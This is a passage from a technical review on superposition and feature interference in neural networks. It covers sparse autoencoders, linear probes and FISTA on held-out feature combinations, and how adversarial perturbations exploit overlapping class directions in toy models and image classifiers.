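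Sparse autoencoders also find clusters. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained many of them on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, started from a feature for historical events that harmed humanity and collected the 36 closest directions in three dictionaries. All of them concerned wars, pandemics, disasters or similar events. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) found that features for informal language in several languages were clearly more similar to one another than randomly chosen features, whose average similarity was about 0.001. An average near zero does not rule out strongly opposed pairs, because positive and negative values cancel. A dictionary can also contain several directions for one feature, which would make clusters look denser than they are in the model. Neither result shows whether features that rarely co-occur have large negative overlaps, which the claim requires.

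### The same overlap on unusual combinations

In the "Christmas" example, overlap that usually helps can cause an error. In a typical passage about Christmas, "December" and other seasonal words raise the readout of "Christmas" towards 1. They also raise it in passages about December that do not mention Christmas, so training adds a negative bias, and the ReLU then removes most of these false readings. The bias still applies when "Christmas" appears without seasonal words, and without their contribution its output is much too low.

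Prieto and colleagues acknowledge this drawback for words in unusual contexts. Their clearest case is "mbar", a unit of air pressure. Other words improved its reconstruction in every held-out passage that contained it, and the network could not reconstruct it without them. They also note that interference will align less well with the correct value when a test passage departs from the correlations in the training data. However, they measured words alone and in ordinary held-out passages, and did not assemble passages with unusual combinations to measure the errors.

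This example is an inference. If "Christmas" points roughly towards December on the circle of months, words associated with July should overlap negatively with it. A passage about Christmas on an Australian beach in midsummer could then produce a lower output than "Christmas" alone.

The effect is easy to calculate in an idealised case where the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane. Each month's direction has a squared length of 1/6, as it would in the best linear autoencoder. Before any bias is added, the readout of January is as follows.

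| Months in the passage | Readout of January |
|---|---|
| December, January and February | 0.46 |
| December and February | 0.29 |
| January only | 0.17 |
| January and July | 0 |

The first row is the usual case, and overlap almost triples the signal. But December and February without January give a higher readout than January alone, so any threshold low enough to detect January alone also produces a false detection in the second row. In the last row, January and July cancel completely. The circle works well for passages that stay within a season. But in two dimensions, the arrangement that makes overlap helpful also gives the most negative overlap to a pair of months that seldom occur together, and the code fails worst on that pair.

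The network in the Wikipedia experiment had more dimensions and could do better than this, though it could also do worse for rare words. Prieto and colleagues found that even words for which the network recovered less than 30% of the variance appeared in the right semantic cluster. The network may therefore represent a rare medical term as little more than "something medical", which is reasonable in a medical article but could be misleading elsewhere.

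### When to expect each arrangement

Shi and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on the distribution of feature values and the training objective as well as on correlation. The experiments suggest the following for networks that reconstruct their features through a ReLU.

| Arrangement of two features | When to expect it | Inputs at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Right angles | Enough dimensions, especially if the features often occur together | None from this pair |
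| Opposite, or nearly so | Few dimensions, and the features seldom or never occur together | Both present |
| Similar directions | Few dimensions or strong weight decay, and the features occur together or in the same contexts | One present without the other |

Features can thus overlap heavily whether they almost always occur together or never do. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove an extreme version of this for sparse autoencoders. Two dictionary directions can be identical even if their coefficients are never active on the same input, or at right angles even if their coefficients always rise and fall together, and the autoencoder can still reconstruct the activations perfectly.

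The sign of the overlap shows which inputs are at risk, but not how large the errors will be. With an overlap of −0.8, two features at full strength nearly cancel each other, but if one is at 1 and the other at 0.1, the first still has a readout of 0.92. Other active features can restore a lost signal or weaken it further. For example, February restores January's signal when December is also active, while July weakens it when neither December nor February is active. Judging whether a pair is dangerous also requires knowing how often the two features occur together, what values they take when they do, which other features are active, and how the rest of the network uses them.

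## Probes and sparse autoencoders tested on held-out feature combinations

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes and sparse autoencoders on some combinations of features and tested them on others, which none of the experiments described so far did. In their smallest example, training inputs contained features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, and test inputs contained features 1 and 3. Both methods read features from activations, and the experiments did not test a network that computes with those features.

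### How a straight boundary becomes bent

Each of the three features has a value between 0 and 1, and a fixed linear map compresses them into two dimensions. The probe predicts whether feature 1 is above 0.5.

If the three values are coordinates in ordinary space, the boundary at 0.5 is a flat plane. At most two features are active, so every input lies on one of three faces that meet at a corner, like the faces of a box. Compression lays these faces side by side in a plane, as a drawing of a box does. The boundary runs parallel to the direction of feature 2 on the face for features 1 and 2, and parallel to the direction of feature 3 on the face for features 1 and 3, so it bends where the two faces meet. A linear probe's boundary must be straight, and its training data cover only one side of the bend.

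Suppose the three directions are at 120 degrees to each other and the direction of feature 1 is twice as long as the other two. To be exact on inputs with features 1 and 2, the probe has to ignore feature 2, so its direction *v* must be at right angles to $w_2$. In a plane, this fixes *v* apart from its scale, and the readout is

$$v \cdot h = f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_3$$

This probe makes no errors in training. Without feature 3, it returns the value of feature 1, and without feature 1, it returns zero or less. But if feature 1 is at 0.9 and feature 3 is at 1, the readout is 0.4, and the probe wrongly classifies feature 1 as below 0.5. When both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the probe is right on 75% of the test inputs. All its errors are misses, so it misses half of the inputs on which feature 1 is above 0.5.

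Barin Pacela and colleagues derived the accuracy for other angles too, and their simulations agreed with the formula. Let φ be the angle between directions 1 and 2, and θ the angle between directions 1 and 3, with a sum of more than 180 degrees. Each unit of feature 3 then lowers the readout by

$$c = \frac{-\sin(\varphi + \theta)}{2 \sin \varphi}$$

The result is equivalent to an accuracy of $1 - c/2$ when *c* is at most one half, and $1/2 + 1/(8c)$ for larger *c*. In this small model, the directions and the spread of values are enough to predict how often a probe that was perfect in training will fail on the new pair.

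A decoder with a bent boundary could classify every input correctly, because the three faces do not overlap in the plane. When Barin Pacela and colleagues made feature 2 the target instead, a linear probe did poorly even on the training combinations, because the training data then included both sides of the bend.

Sparse autoencoders are nonlinear, but they also failed on the new pair. Barin Pacela and colleagues added an encoder layer of 256 units to one, and it then reconstructed the features nearly perfectly on familiar combinations. However, it assigned every input with the new pair to a combination from its training data.

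### The width needed for linear and sparse recovery

Linear recovery reads each feature with one fixed projection, and the number of dimensions it needs grows almost as fast as $k^2$, where *k* is the number of active features. Sparse recovery searches for a small set of features that explains the activation, and it needs only order $k \log(d/k)$ dimensions, where *d* is the total number of features. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin Pacela and colleagues estimate that linear recovery needs about 20,000 dimensions and sparse recovery about 920.

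The figure for linear recovery comes from a bound that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved. Suppose *k* features are active, none has a value above 1, and no overlap exceeds μ. The interference in any readout is then at most about $k\mu$. Keeping it below a tolerance ε requires μ to be no larger than $\varepsilon/k$. Among *d* random directions, the largest overlap falls to μ once the width reaches the order of $\log d / \mu^2$. Substituting $\varepsilon/k$ for μ gives a sufficient width of order

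$$\frac{k^2 \log d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Doubling the number of active features therefore quadruples this width, but only roughly doubles the width for sparse recovery.

Garg and colleagues also proved that choosing better directions cannot reduce the required width much. If the layer is much narrower than $k^2$, some feature's readout picks up more than $\varepsilon/k$ in magnitude from each of at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these contributions have the same sign, so an input that activates those $k$ features together pushes the readout's error past the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Adding a bias and a ReLU does not help much. Neither can reverse the order of two readouts, so if the output after the ReLU separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the plain readout does too.

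Both widths are for recovering every combination of up to *k* features, including those that never occur in real data. Sparse recovery also assumes that the decoder has access to the feature directions, and that no two sparse combinations produce the same or nearly the same activation vector. Random directions meet the second condition with high probability if the layer is wide enough.

The numbers are less reliable than the ordering, because Barin Pacela and colleagues got 920 and 20,000 by setting unknown constants to 1. In their simulations, sparse recovery began to work at about twice the number of dimensions given by the basic formula, which would be about 1,840 here. For linear recovery, the explicit construction by Garg and colleagues would need about 2.6 million dimensions, more than the number of features, at a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure.

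A guarantee for one combination is much cheaper than a guarantee for all of them. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a single set of *k* active features, chosen without regard to the directions. If the directions are random, every linear readout is within ε of its correct value with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when the width is at least

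$$\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2d}{\delta}$$

The number of dimensions needed grows with *k* instead of $k^2$. For 100 active features out of a million, with the same tolerance and chance of failure, it is about 15,000. But trained directions, unlike random ones, depend on which features occur together. The toy autoencoders gave opposite directions to features that never occurred together, so a held-out pair could have far more interference than Vompa's formula allows.

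Interference also depends on the readout directions. Garg and colleagues describe an extreme case where all the feature directions are nearly parallel, yet linear readouts still recover every feature. They add one large vector to every feature direction and a second, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout direction. The component that the feature directions share then doesn't affect the readouts. This is impossible if all these vectors must have lengths close to 1.

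### Per-input inference with FISTA

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes all its coefficients in one pass, using weights that it learned from the training data. Sparse coding instead solves a new optimisation problem for each activation vector. Given a dictionary *D*, it looks for the coefficients *z* that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of *h*, and the second penalises large or numerous coefficients. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

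FISTA, short for fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, finds the minimum by repeating a few operations:

1. Start with every coefficient at zero.
2. Subtract the current reconstruction $Dz$ from *h* to get the residual, the part that the coefficients do not yet explain.
3. Project the residual onto every dictionary direction, and change each coefficient by a fraction η of the result.
4. Move every coefficient towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, and set it to zero if it would cross zero.
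5. Move a little further in the direction of the latest change, which speeds up convergence, and return to step 2.

FISTA removes interference by subtracting the reconstruction. Suppose only A is active, at value 1, and A and B have an overlap of 0.6. A single projection gives B a false readout of 0.6. With η at 0.5 and without steps 4 and 5, the coefficients of A and B are 0.5 and 0.3 after the first round, 0.66 and 0.3 after the second, and 0.74 and 0.25 after the third. As A's coefficient explains more of the activation, B's falls, and the coefficients converge to 1 and 0. With the penalty included and λ at 0.1, they converge to 0.9 and 0, so FISTA finds the right feature but slightly underestimates its value.

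Which features occurred together in training can affect FISTA's results only through the dictionary. This makes it a useful comparison, because the researcher can change the dictionary and keep the inference the same.

### Results for five ways of reading the same activations

For the larger experiments, Barin Pacela and colleagues created between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with ten active at once, and compressed them with a random matrix. One setting had 100 features in 47 dimensions. When feature 1 was active, the other active features all came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in testing. Training also included inputs without feature 1, in which any of the other features could appear together. The label was again whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5.

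The recovery score is the average correlation between each inferred feature and the true feature it was matched to, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. The same kind of simple classifier was also trained on each method's output and tested for accuracy on the held-out combinations.

| Method | Recovery score | Accuracy on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Below 0.1 at 10,000 features | 0.83 at up to 500 features |
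| SAE encoder | About 0.15 to 0.4 | No consistent advantage over the linear probe |
| FISTA with the SAE's dictionary | About the same as the encoder | No consistent gain over the encoder |
| FISTA with a dictionary from classical dictionary learning | 0.75 to 0.95, falling to about 0.3 at 10,000 features | 0.92 at up to 500 features |
| FISTA with the true dictionary | At least 0.95 | About 0.97 at every size |

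Classical dictionary learning alternates between running FISTA on the training examples and adjusting the directions to improve the reconstruction. The paper gives the lowest score for the true dictionary as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in its conclusion, but the accuracy is the same in both.

The last row shows that the compression had not destroyed the information. FISTA used the same activation vectors and steps with the true dictionary as with the SAE's, so only the directions differed. If different sets of feature values had produced the same activation, as happened when three equal features at 120 degrees cancelled out, knowing the true directions would not have been enough to distinguish them. FISTA must therefore have failed with the SAE's dictionary because of the directions the SAE learned.

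Missing combinations alone do not explain the failures, because the same type of classifier, trained on the same restricted combinations, was about 97% accurate when it received the values from FISTA with the true dictionary. Feature 1 had only certain partners in training, so a classifier could have learned to rely on those partners instead of on feature 1. But that would cause failures in testing even without any overlap, so it would have lowered accuracy with the true dictionary too.

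Checks on the learned directions support this diagnosis. With 5,000 features, the SAE directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. Their lengths were about right, and correcting them did not improve recovery. When ten features were present, one type of SAE activated about 120, of which about one was correct. Another type, Top-K, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, activated about ten, but almost all were wrong. With 100 features, the recovery score of classical dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000, whereas two types of SAE levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 and a third got worse as the data increased.

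It is less clear how much the encoder contributes to the failures. In the abstract of the conference version of *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures mainly to the one-pass encoder and report that per-input inference substantially improves results even with an SAE's dictionary. The longer version concludes that replacing the encoder does not close the gap, although its appendix reports consistent improvements from doing so. For instance, with 5,000 features and a better value of λ, FISTA raised the recovery score on some SAE dictionaries from about 0.25 to 0.4. Both versions find that inference with accurate directions works on held-out combinations, but they differ on how much improving inference helps when the directions are inaccurate.

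Held-out combinations could make a dictionary harder to learn. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, if the data include every combination of features, an efficient dictionary must either match the true one or sometimes use at least twice as many features to describe an input. Data with a held-out pair do not meet this condition. Classical dictionary learning still found good directions in the smaller experiments, so the missing combinations did not make the task impossible.

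The true-dictionary result depends on the random matrix. In the pentagon described earlier, FISTA would return B when A and C are both fully active, even with the correct directions. The random matrix also gave feature 1 no more overlap with its unfamiliar partners than with its familiar ones. The experiment therefore tests how well these methods read new combinations, but not whether training a network makes those combinations unusually hard to read.

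### Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Barin Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used eight text-classification datasets, including biographies, product reviews, news articles and computer code. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the output of each method and tested it on new texts. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Model | Linear probe on raw activations | SAE | FISTA with classical dictionary learning |
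|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

The dictionaries had 2,048 directions for Pythia and 16,384 for Gemma. On Gemma, FISTA was more accurate than the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and more accurate than the linear probe on six. FISTA's average advantage over the linear probe was only 0.17 points on each model.

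These ordinary probing tests used new texts but did not withhold any known combination of features from training. Barin Pacela and colleagues acknowledge this and say that no public natural-language benchmark withholds such combinations. The results show that per-input inference is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, and that the linear probe loses little performance on these tasks. The tests do not estimate how often any of the methods would fail on a new combination.

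The task comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which also tested probes under covariate shift, where the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Such a shift can introduce new feature combinations, but it can also change the topic, the style or the frequency of individual features, so a drop in accuracy would not show that a new combination caused the errors.

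Vompa compared inference methods on real activations differently, by replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much the model's loss increased. On the language model Qwen3-4B, a one-pass Top-K SAE increased the loss by about 0.10. An SAE that selects one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution increased it by 0.04, but another iterative SAE increased it by 0.13 after 16 rounds. Iterative inference can therefore preserve more of what the model uses than a single pass does, though some versions preserve less. These tests did not hold out feature combinations either.

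### From a reader's error to a network's error

The held-out tests measured errors only in the probes and SAEs that the researchers attached to the activations. The synthetic experiments had no later network where errors could occur, because the activations came directly from a random matrix.

A network's later layers could recover features more accurately than a linear probe. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement an iterative sparse recovery method similar to FISTA. So a model could handle the pair of features 1 and 3 correctly even if a linear probe on the same activations missed feature 1.

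The network's later layers could also do worse than FISTA. A neuron in the next layer usually applies a nonlinear function to a single projection, so the limits Garg and colleagues proved for linear readouts apply to it too. If the network was trained only on the familiar pairs, the neuron could learn the same straight boundary as the probe. FISTA's success with the true dictionary would then show that the information was present, but not that the network used it correctly.

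To attribute an error to the network, a researcher would first have to find a task on which the model handles each feature correctly in familiar combinations but gives a wrong output when two rarely combined features occur together. Rare inputs can cause errors for many reasons, so equally rare pairs with little interference would serve as controls. She would then need to measure interference along the directions that the later layers read, which may differ from those of a probe or an SAE.

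Even if errors coincided with interference, this would not establish that interference causes them. On Shi and colleagues' scale for grading evidence about features, a claim about the network's computation requires an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. The researcher could remove the interfering part of one feature's contribution, keep the rest of the activation vector unchanged, and check whether the output becomes correct. She could also add the same amount of interference to an input without the second feature and check whether the error appears.

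## Image classifiers under adversarial perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network itself, rather than a probe attached to it, misclassifies it, though a person would still give it the original label. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that overlap between features makes such attacks possible, and later experiments tested this in toy networks and image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues note that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce, which makes these attacks relevant to rare combinations.

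### Searched inputs and rare natural inputs

An attacker looks for the worst combination available, whereas a rare natural combination arises without regard to the network's weaknesses. Suppose an absent feature has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 400 others. The attacker may change the values of those 400 by a total length of ε, meaning the square root of the summed squares of the changes. Spreading the change evenly moves the absent feature's readout by

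$$400 \times 0.05 \times \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{400}} = \varepsilon$$

A random change of the same length as the attacker's would typically move the readout by only 0.05ε. When ε is 0.5, the attacker creates a false readout of 0.5 by raising each feature by 0.025, while a random change creates one of about 0.025.

A natural collision usually involves a few features at full strength, and those features must overlap heavily. A successful attack therefore shows that a harmful combination exists, but not that it occurs naturally. Attributing errors on natural images to interference, such as swapping the colours of two objects, needs separate evidence.

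Most of the experiments below use projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for adversarial perturbations. This method calculates which small change to the input would increase the network's loss fastest, takes a step in that direction and repeats. If the total change exceeds the permitted size after a step, PGD shrinks it.

### Picking the class with the most evidence

Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task whose correct answer they could recalculate after any change to the input. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero. Every number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one whose evidence has the largest sum. The network compresses the list into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score $z_c$ for each class:

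$$h = \sum_i x_i v_i, \qquad z_c = w_c \cdot h$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction that input *i* adds to the narrow layer, and $w_c$ is the readout direction of class *c*. After training, each $v_i$ nearly matched the readout direction of its own class. The networks were more than 95% accurate. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the prediction without changing the correct class.

Suppose the attacker wants the network to choose a target class *t* instead of the source class *s*. Changing each input by $\delta_i$ changes the gap $z_t - z_s$ by

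$$\sum_i \delta_i \; v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

For a given total length of perturbation, this sum is largest when each change is proportional to its own coefficient:

$$\delta_i \propto v_i \cdot w_t - v_i \cdot w_s$$

If input *i* is evidence for some third class, the right-hand side is that class's overlap with the target minus its overlap with the source. When all the directions are at right angles, both overlaps are zero, so the attacker gains nothing by changing evidence for a third class.

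An example by Stevinson and colleagues shows how such evidence can cause an error. Class 1 points along (1, 0), class 2 along (0, 1) and class 3 along (0.71, −0.71), so class 3 has an overlap of 0.71 with class 1 and −0.71 with class 2.

| Evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Scores of classes 1, 2 and 3 | Correct class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0 | 0.40, 0.50, −0.07 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.47, 0.43, 0.03 | 2 | 1 |

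A little evidence for class 3 makes the network output class 1. If class 3's direction were midway between the other two, the same evidence would raise both their scores equally and could not change which was higher. Both cases have the same number of dimensions, so the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number.

PGD found perturbations close to the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. For random directions, it was about zero. Adding biases and a ReLU to the class scores did not change the results for 30 and 90 classes.

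This match is weaker evidence than it appears. The network is linear, so the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the gap between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. The formula holds whether or not the directions overlap. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because any perturbation that widens the gap in the target's favour must have a positive cosine similarity with the prediction.

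In a control experiment, Stevinson and colleagues gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes. The network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size they tested. Every perturbation that changed the network's choice also changed the correct answer.

They also kept the width of the layer fixed and added classes. The table shows accuracy under attack.

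| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls steeply as more classes share the same dimensions. The 8% error rate with five classes in five dimensions may reflect ordinary mistakes, since this measure counts any wrong prediction. Adding classes probably also makes near-ties for the top score more common, so overlap may not explain the whole decline. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class, as the formula predicts.

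### Attacks that transfer between networks

The same task shows how co-occurrence in the training data affects which attacks work. Stevinson and colleagues used three kinds of training data and trained ten networks on each, from different random starts. In the first kind, the evidence for different classes was independent. In the second, classes were coupled in pairs so that evidence for both partners appeared together. In the third, classes were arranged in a circle so that evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together.

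With independent evidence, different networks learned different arrangements. Paired evidence put partners at right angles but left the other angles free. Circular evidence fixed the order of the classes, and the networks learned nearly the same arrangement apart from a rotation. A perturbation that fooled one network also fooled another 5% of the time with independent evidence, 33% with paired evidence and 98% with circular evidence.

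In the formula, the best perturbation depends only on the inner products between directions, which don't change when all the directions are rotated together. Two networks whose arrangements are rotated copies of each other therefore have the same weaknesses.

The transfer results are better evidence that the geometry matters than the cosine match is, because the same kind of altered input succeeded or failed depending on the receiving network's directions. They don't independently confirm the similar finding in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, an earlier version of the same paper.

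### Vision transformers with a narrow final layer

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence. They inserted a narrow linear layer just before the class scores and varied its width. The CIFAR-10 dataset consists of small photographs in 10 classes, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

The attacker now changes pixels, and many nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and the narrow layer. To test whether the class directions still predict the attack, Stevinson and colleagues computed two numbers for every class *c*:

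$$r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s), \qquad a_c = g_c \cdot \delta$$

The number $r_c$ is the effect on class *c* predicted from the final weights alone. The number $a_c$ is an estimate of the actual effect, calculated using the gradient $g_c$, the rate at which the score of class *c* changes with each pixel. In one attack that made the network label a truck as a car, the perturbation also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

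For each successful attack, they calculated the correlation between the two lists of numbers, excluding the source and target classes. The attack is designed to raise the target's score and lower the source's, and $r_c$ has the same signs for those two classes by construction. Including them would give a high correlation even if the directions predicted nothing about the other classes.

| Dataset and layer width | Correlation | Average size of overlap | Accuracy on unaltered images |
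|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 dimensions | 0.89 | 0.61 | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 dimensions | 0.81 | 0.43 | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 dimensions | 0.59 | 0.23 | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 dimensions | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 dimensions | 0.61 | 0.16 | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 30 dimensions | 0.48 | 0.12 | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 dimensions | 0.42 | 0.08 | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 dimensions | 0.34 | 0.06 | 70.2% |

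The correlation falls as the layer widens, and this trend is unlikely to reflect differences in accuracy instead of overlap. The narrowest network is much less accurate on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy changes by only about four percentage points. When Stevinson and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2% while the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

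A more serious difficulty is that geometry alone produces part of the trend. The class scores are linear in the narrow layer, so $a_c$ is approximately the projection of $w_c$ onto the shift that the perturbation causes there. Both lists are therefore projections of the same class directions, one onto the actual shift and the other onto $w_t - w_s$. In two dimensions, these shifts cannot differ in many ways. If ten class directions are evenly spaced in a plane, the correlation over all ten classes equals the cosine of the angle between the two shifts. A shift in a random direction that favours the target over the source would give a correlation of about 0.64 on average.

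With ten dimensions, by contrast, the class directions can be almost at right angles to each other. Then $r_c$ is close to zero for every class other than the source and target, leaving little to correlate. The measured 0.89 is still well above 0.64, so the attacks followed the predicted direction more closely than necessary.

The effect can occur without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues removed the layer and increased weight decay, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

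These experiments do not test whether rare co-occurrence creates the overlap. Every CIFAR image has one label, so no two classes occur together as labels, yet some class directions, such as those for "cat" and "dog", are much closer than others. Stevinson and colleagues think the arrangement reflects which classes the network confuses. When they used a vision transformer pretrained on millions of other images, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the classes became roughly evenly spaced in an order that varied between runs.

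### A three and a zero read as a five

An experiment with handwritten digits comes closer to testing a rare combination of features. In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, a draft from the security company NCC Group, Wilkinson and Anley argue that training gives a network little reason to prevent interference between features that do not occur together. They tested this on MNIST, whose images each contain one digit.

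The network computes up to 128 features from the pixels and then splits into two branches. One branch sends the features straight to the final classifier. The other compresses them into two dimensions, reconstructs them with the same matrix and a ReLU, and sends the result to the same classifier. Compression lowers accuracy on ordinary digits only slightly, from 95.81% to 94.34%.

In the two-dimensional layer, the features for 5 lie between some of those for 3 and some of those for 0. Wilkinson and Anley therefore predicted that activating a 3 feature and a 0 feature together would look like a 5. For each of the two features, they took the image that activates it most strongly, then added the two images. The compressed activation pointed towards the features for 5, several of those features became active after reconstruction, and the classifier confidently chose 5. In the branch without compression,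 3 had the highest score, but no class had a high score.

The mechanism is the same as in the pentagon, where A and C together produced a readout of B. The wrong answer was predictable from the feature directions, and the comparison between branches is evidence that compression caused it. But the example is one artificial image, and two dimensions for nearly 40 active features is extreme compression. A stronger test would compare many pairs of digits whose combined direction points at a third digit with many pairs whose combined direction does not.

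### Changing superposition and measuring robustness

If overlap makes networks vulnerable, changing the amount of superposition should change their robustness to attack. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with the ReLU autoencoder described earlier, using 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on inputs that ranged from every feature being active to one in ten. Sparser inputs made the networks represent more features. Each attack changed an input by 10% of the average input length to increase the reconstruction error.

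Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dropped when the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain this drop. A likely reason is that a feature in an opposite pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker cannot combine small contributions from many other features.

The experiment changed superposition by making the data more or less sparse, and sparsity might affect vulnerability in other ways. Gorton and Lewis argue that any such effect should work against their result, because fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open for an attack to pass through. This makes it plausible that superposition affects vulnerability in the toy network, though a cleaner test would vary the feature directions while keeping the data the same.

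Stevinson and colleagues changed the superposition of class directions in real image classifiers by adding a narrow layer to their vision transformers. Changing the layer's width barely affected robustness. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by at most 2 out of 255 brightness levels, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with 2 dimensions and 13.8% with 10. The attack removed about 80% of the correct answers that the narrowest network gave on unaltered images in the same runs, and about 85% for the widest.

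As the layer narrowed, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in line with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. Stevinson and colleagues present this as evidence against the alternative explanation that compression makes networks fragile by reducing their capacity. But widening the layer also reduced the average overlap between class directions by a factor of five without making the network harder to attack. In these networks, the class directions help to predict which other scores an attack will change, but not how easily it will succeed.

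Both results are compatible with Stevinson and colleagues' conclusion that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. An attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the image, and a deep network has weaknesses in its earlier layers that a wider final layer does not remove.

### Changing robustness and measuring superposition

Gorton and Lewis also tested how superposition changes under adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained autoencoders represented fewer features per dimension than the standard ones. Many were also more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the number of features per dimension does not fully determine vulnerability.

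The researchers could only estimate superposition indirectly in ResNet18 networks trained on photographs. They trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations and found that robust networks' activations were easier to reconstruct with a given number of active features. They interpret this as less superposition, but robust networks' activations could also be simpler for some other reason.

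The same sparse autoencoders give some evidence that attacks produce unusual combinations of features. In the network's last stage, ordinary images activated an average of 126 dictionary features, and images altered by PGD activated 351. Images altered by a weaker, single-step attack activated only 128. The extra features may not all be real, because sparse autoencoders can misidentify the features in unfamiliar combinations, as the synthetic tests on held-out pairs showed.

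*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop features that are easy to disturb, leaving fewer to store. The paper uses the same kind of toy autoencoder. Its main test multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of 70 by 0.2, and the paper labelled the weaker features "non-robust" in advance. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70. At the two highest levels, the standard network kept every feature, so low values alone did not cause the adversarially trained network to drop them.

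The exact match is less surprising given the size of the attack. A rough calculation from the stated settings suggests that the permitted change was more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take, so an attacker could easily hide or imitate one. The last step of the proposed explanation is also nearly true by definition, because the paper measures superposition by the total squared length of the feature directions, and dropping a feature reduces its length almost to zero. The experiment adds a plausible account of how robustness reduces superposition in a toy network, but it does not test whether reducing superposition would make a network robust.

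Adversarial training does not always have this effect in image classifiers. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features in use from sparse autoencoders. If $p_i$ is feature *i*'s share of the total activation, their effective number of features is

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

The effective number of features, $F$, is 10 when ten features are equally active and smaller when a few of them dominate. Adversarial training increased $F$ to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers gained up to four times as many.

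This contradicts the prediction that robust networks always have less superposition, at least if *F* is a good measure of it. But *F* depends on how evenly activity is spread over the dictionary, not on the angles between its directions. A robust network could therefore use more features and still arrange them to reduce harmful overlaps. Bereska and colleagues say their experiments do not establish a causal link between superposition and robustness. They suggest restricting superposition through the network's design and measuring whether robustness changes.

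## Vision-language models that mix up objects and attributes

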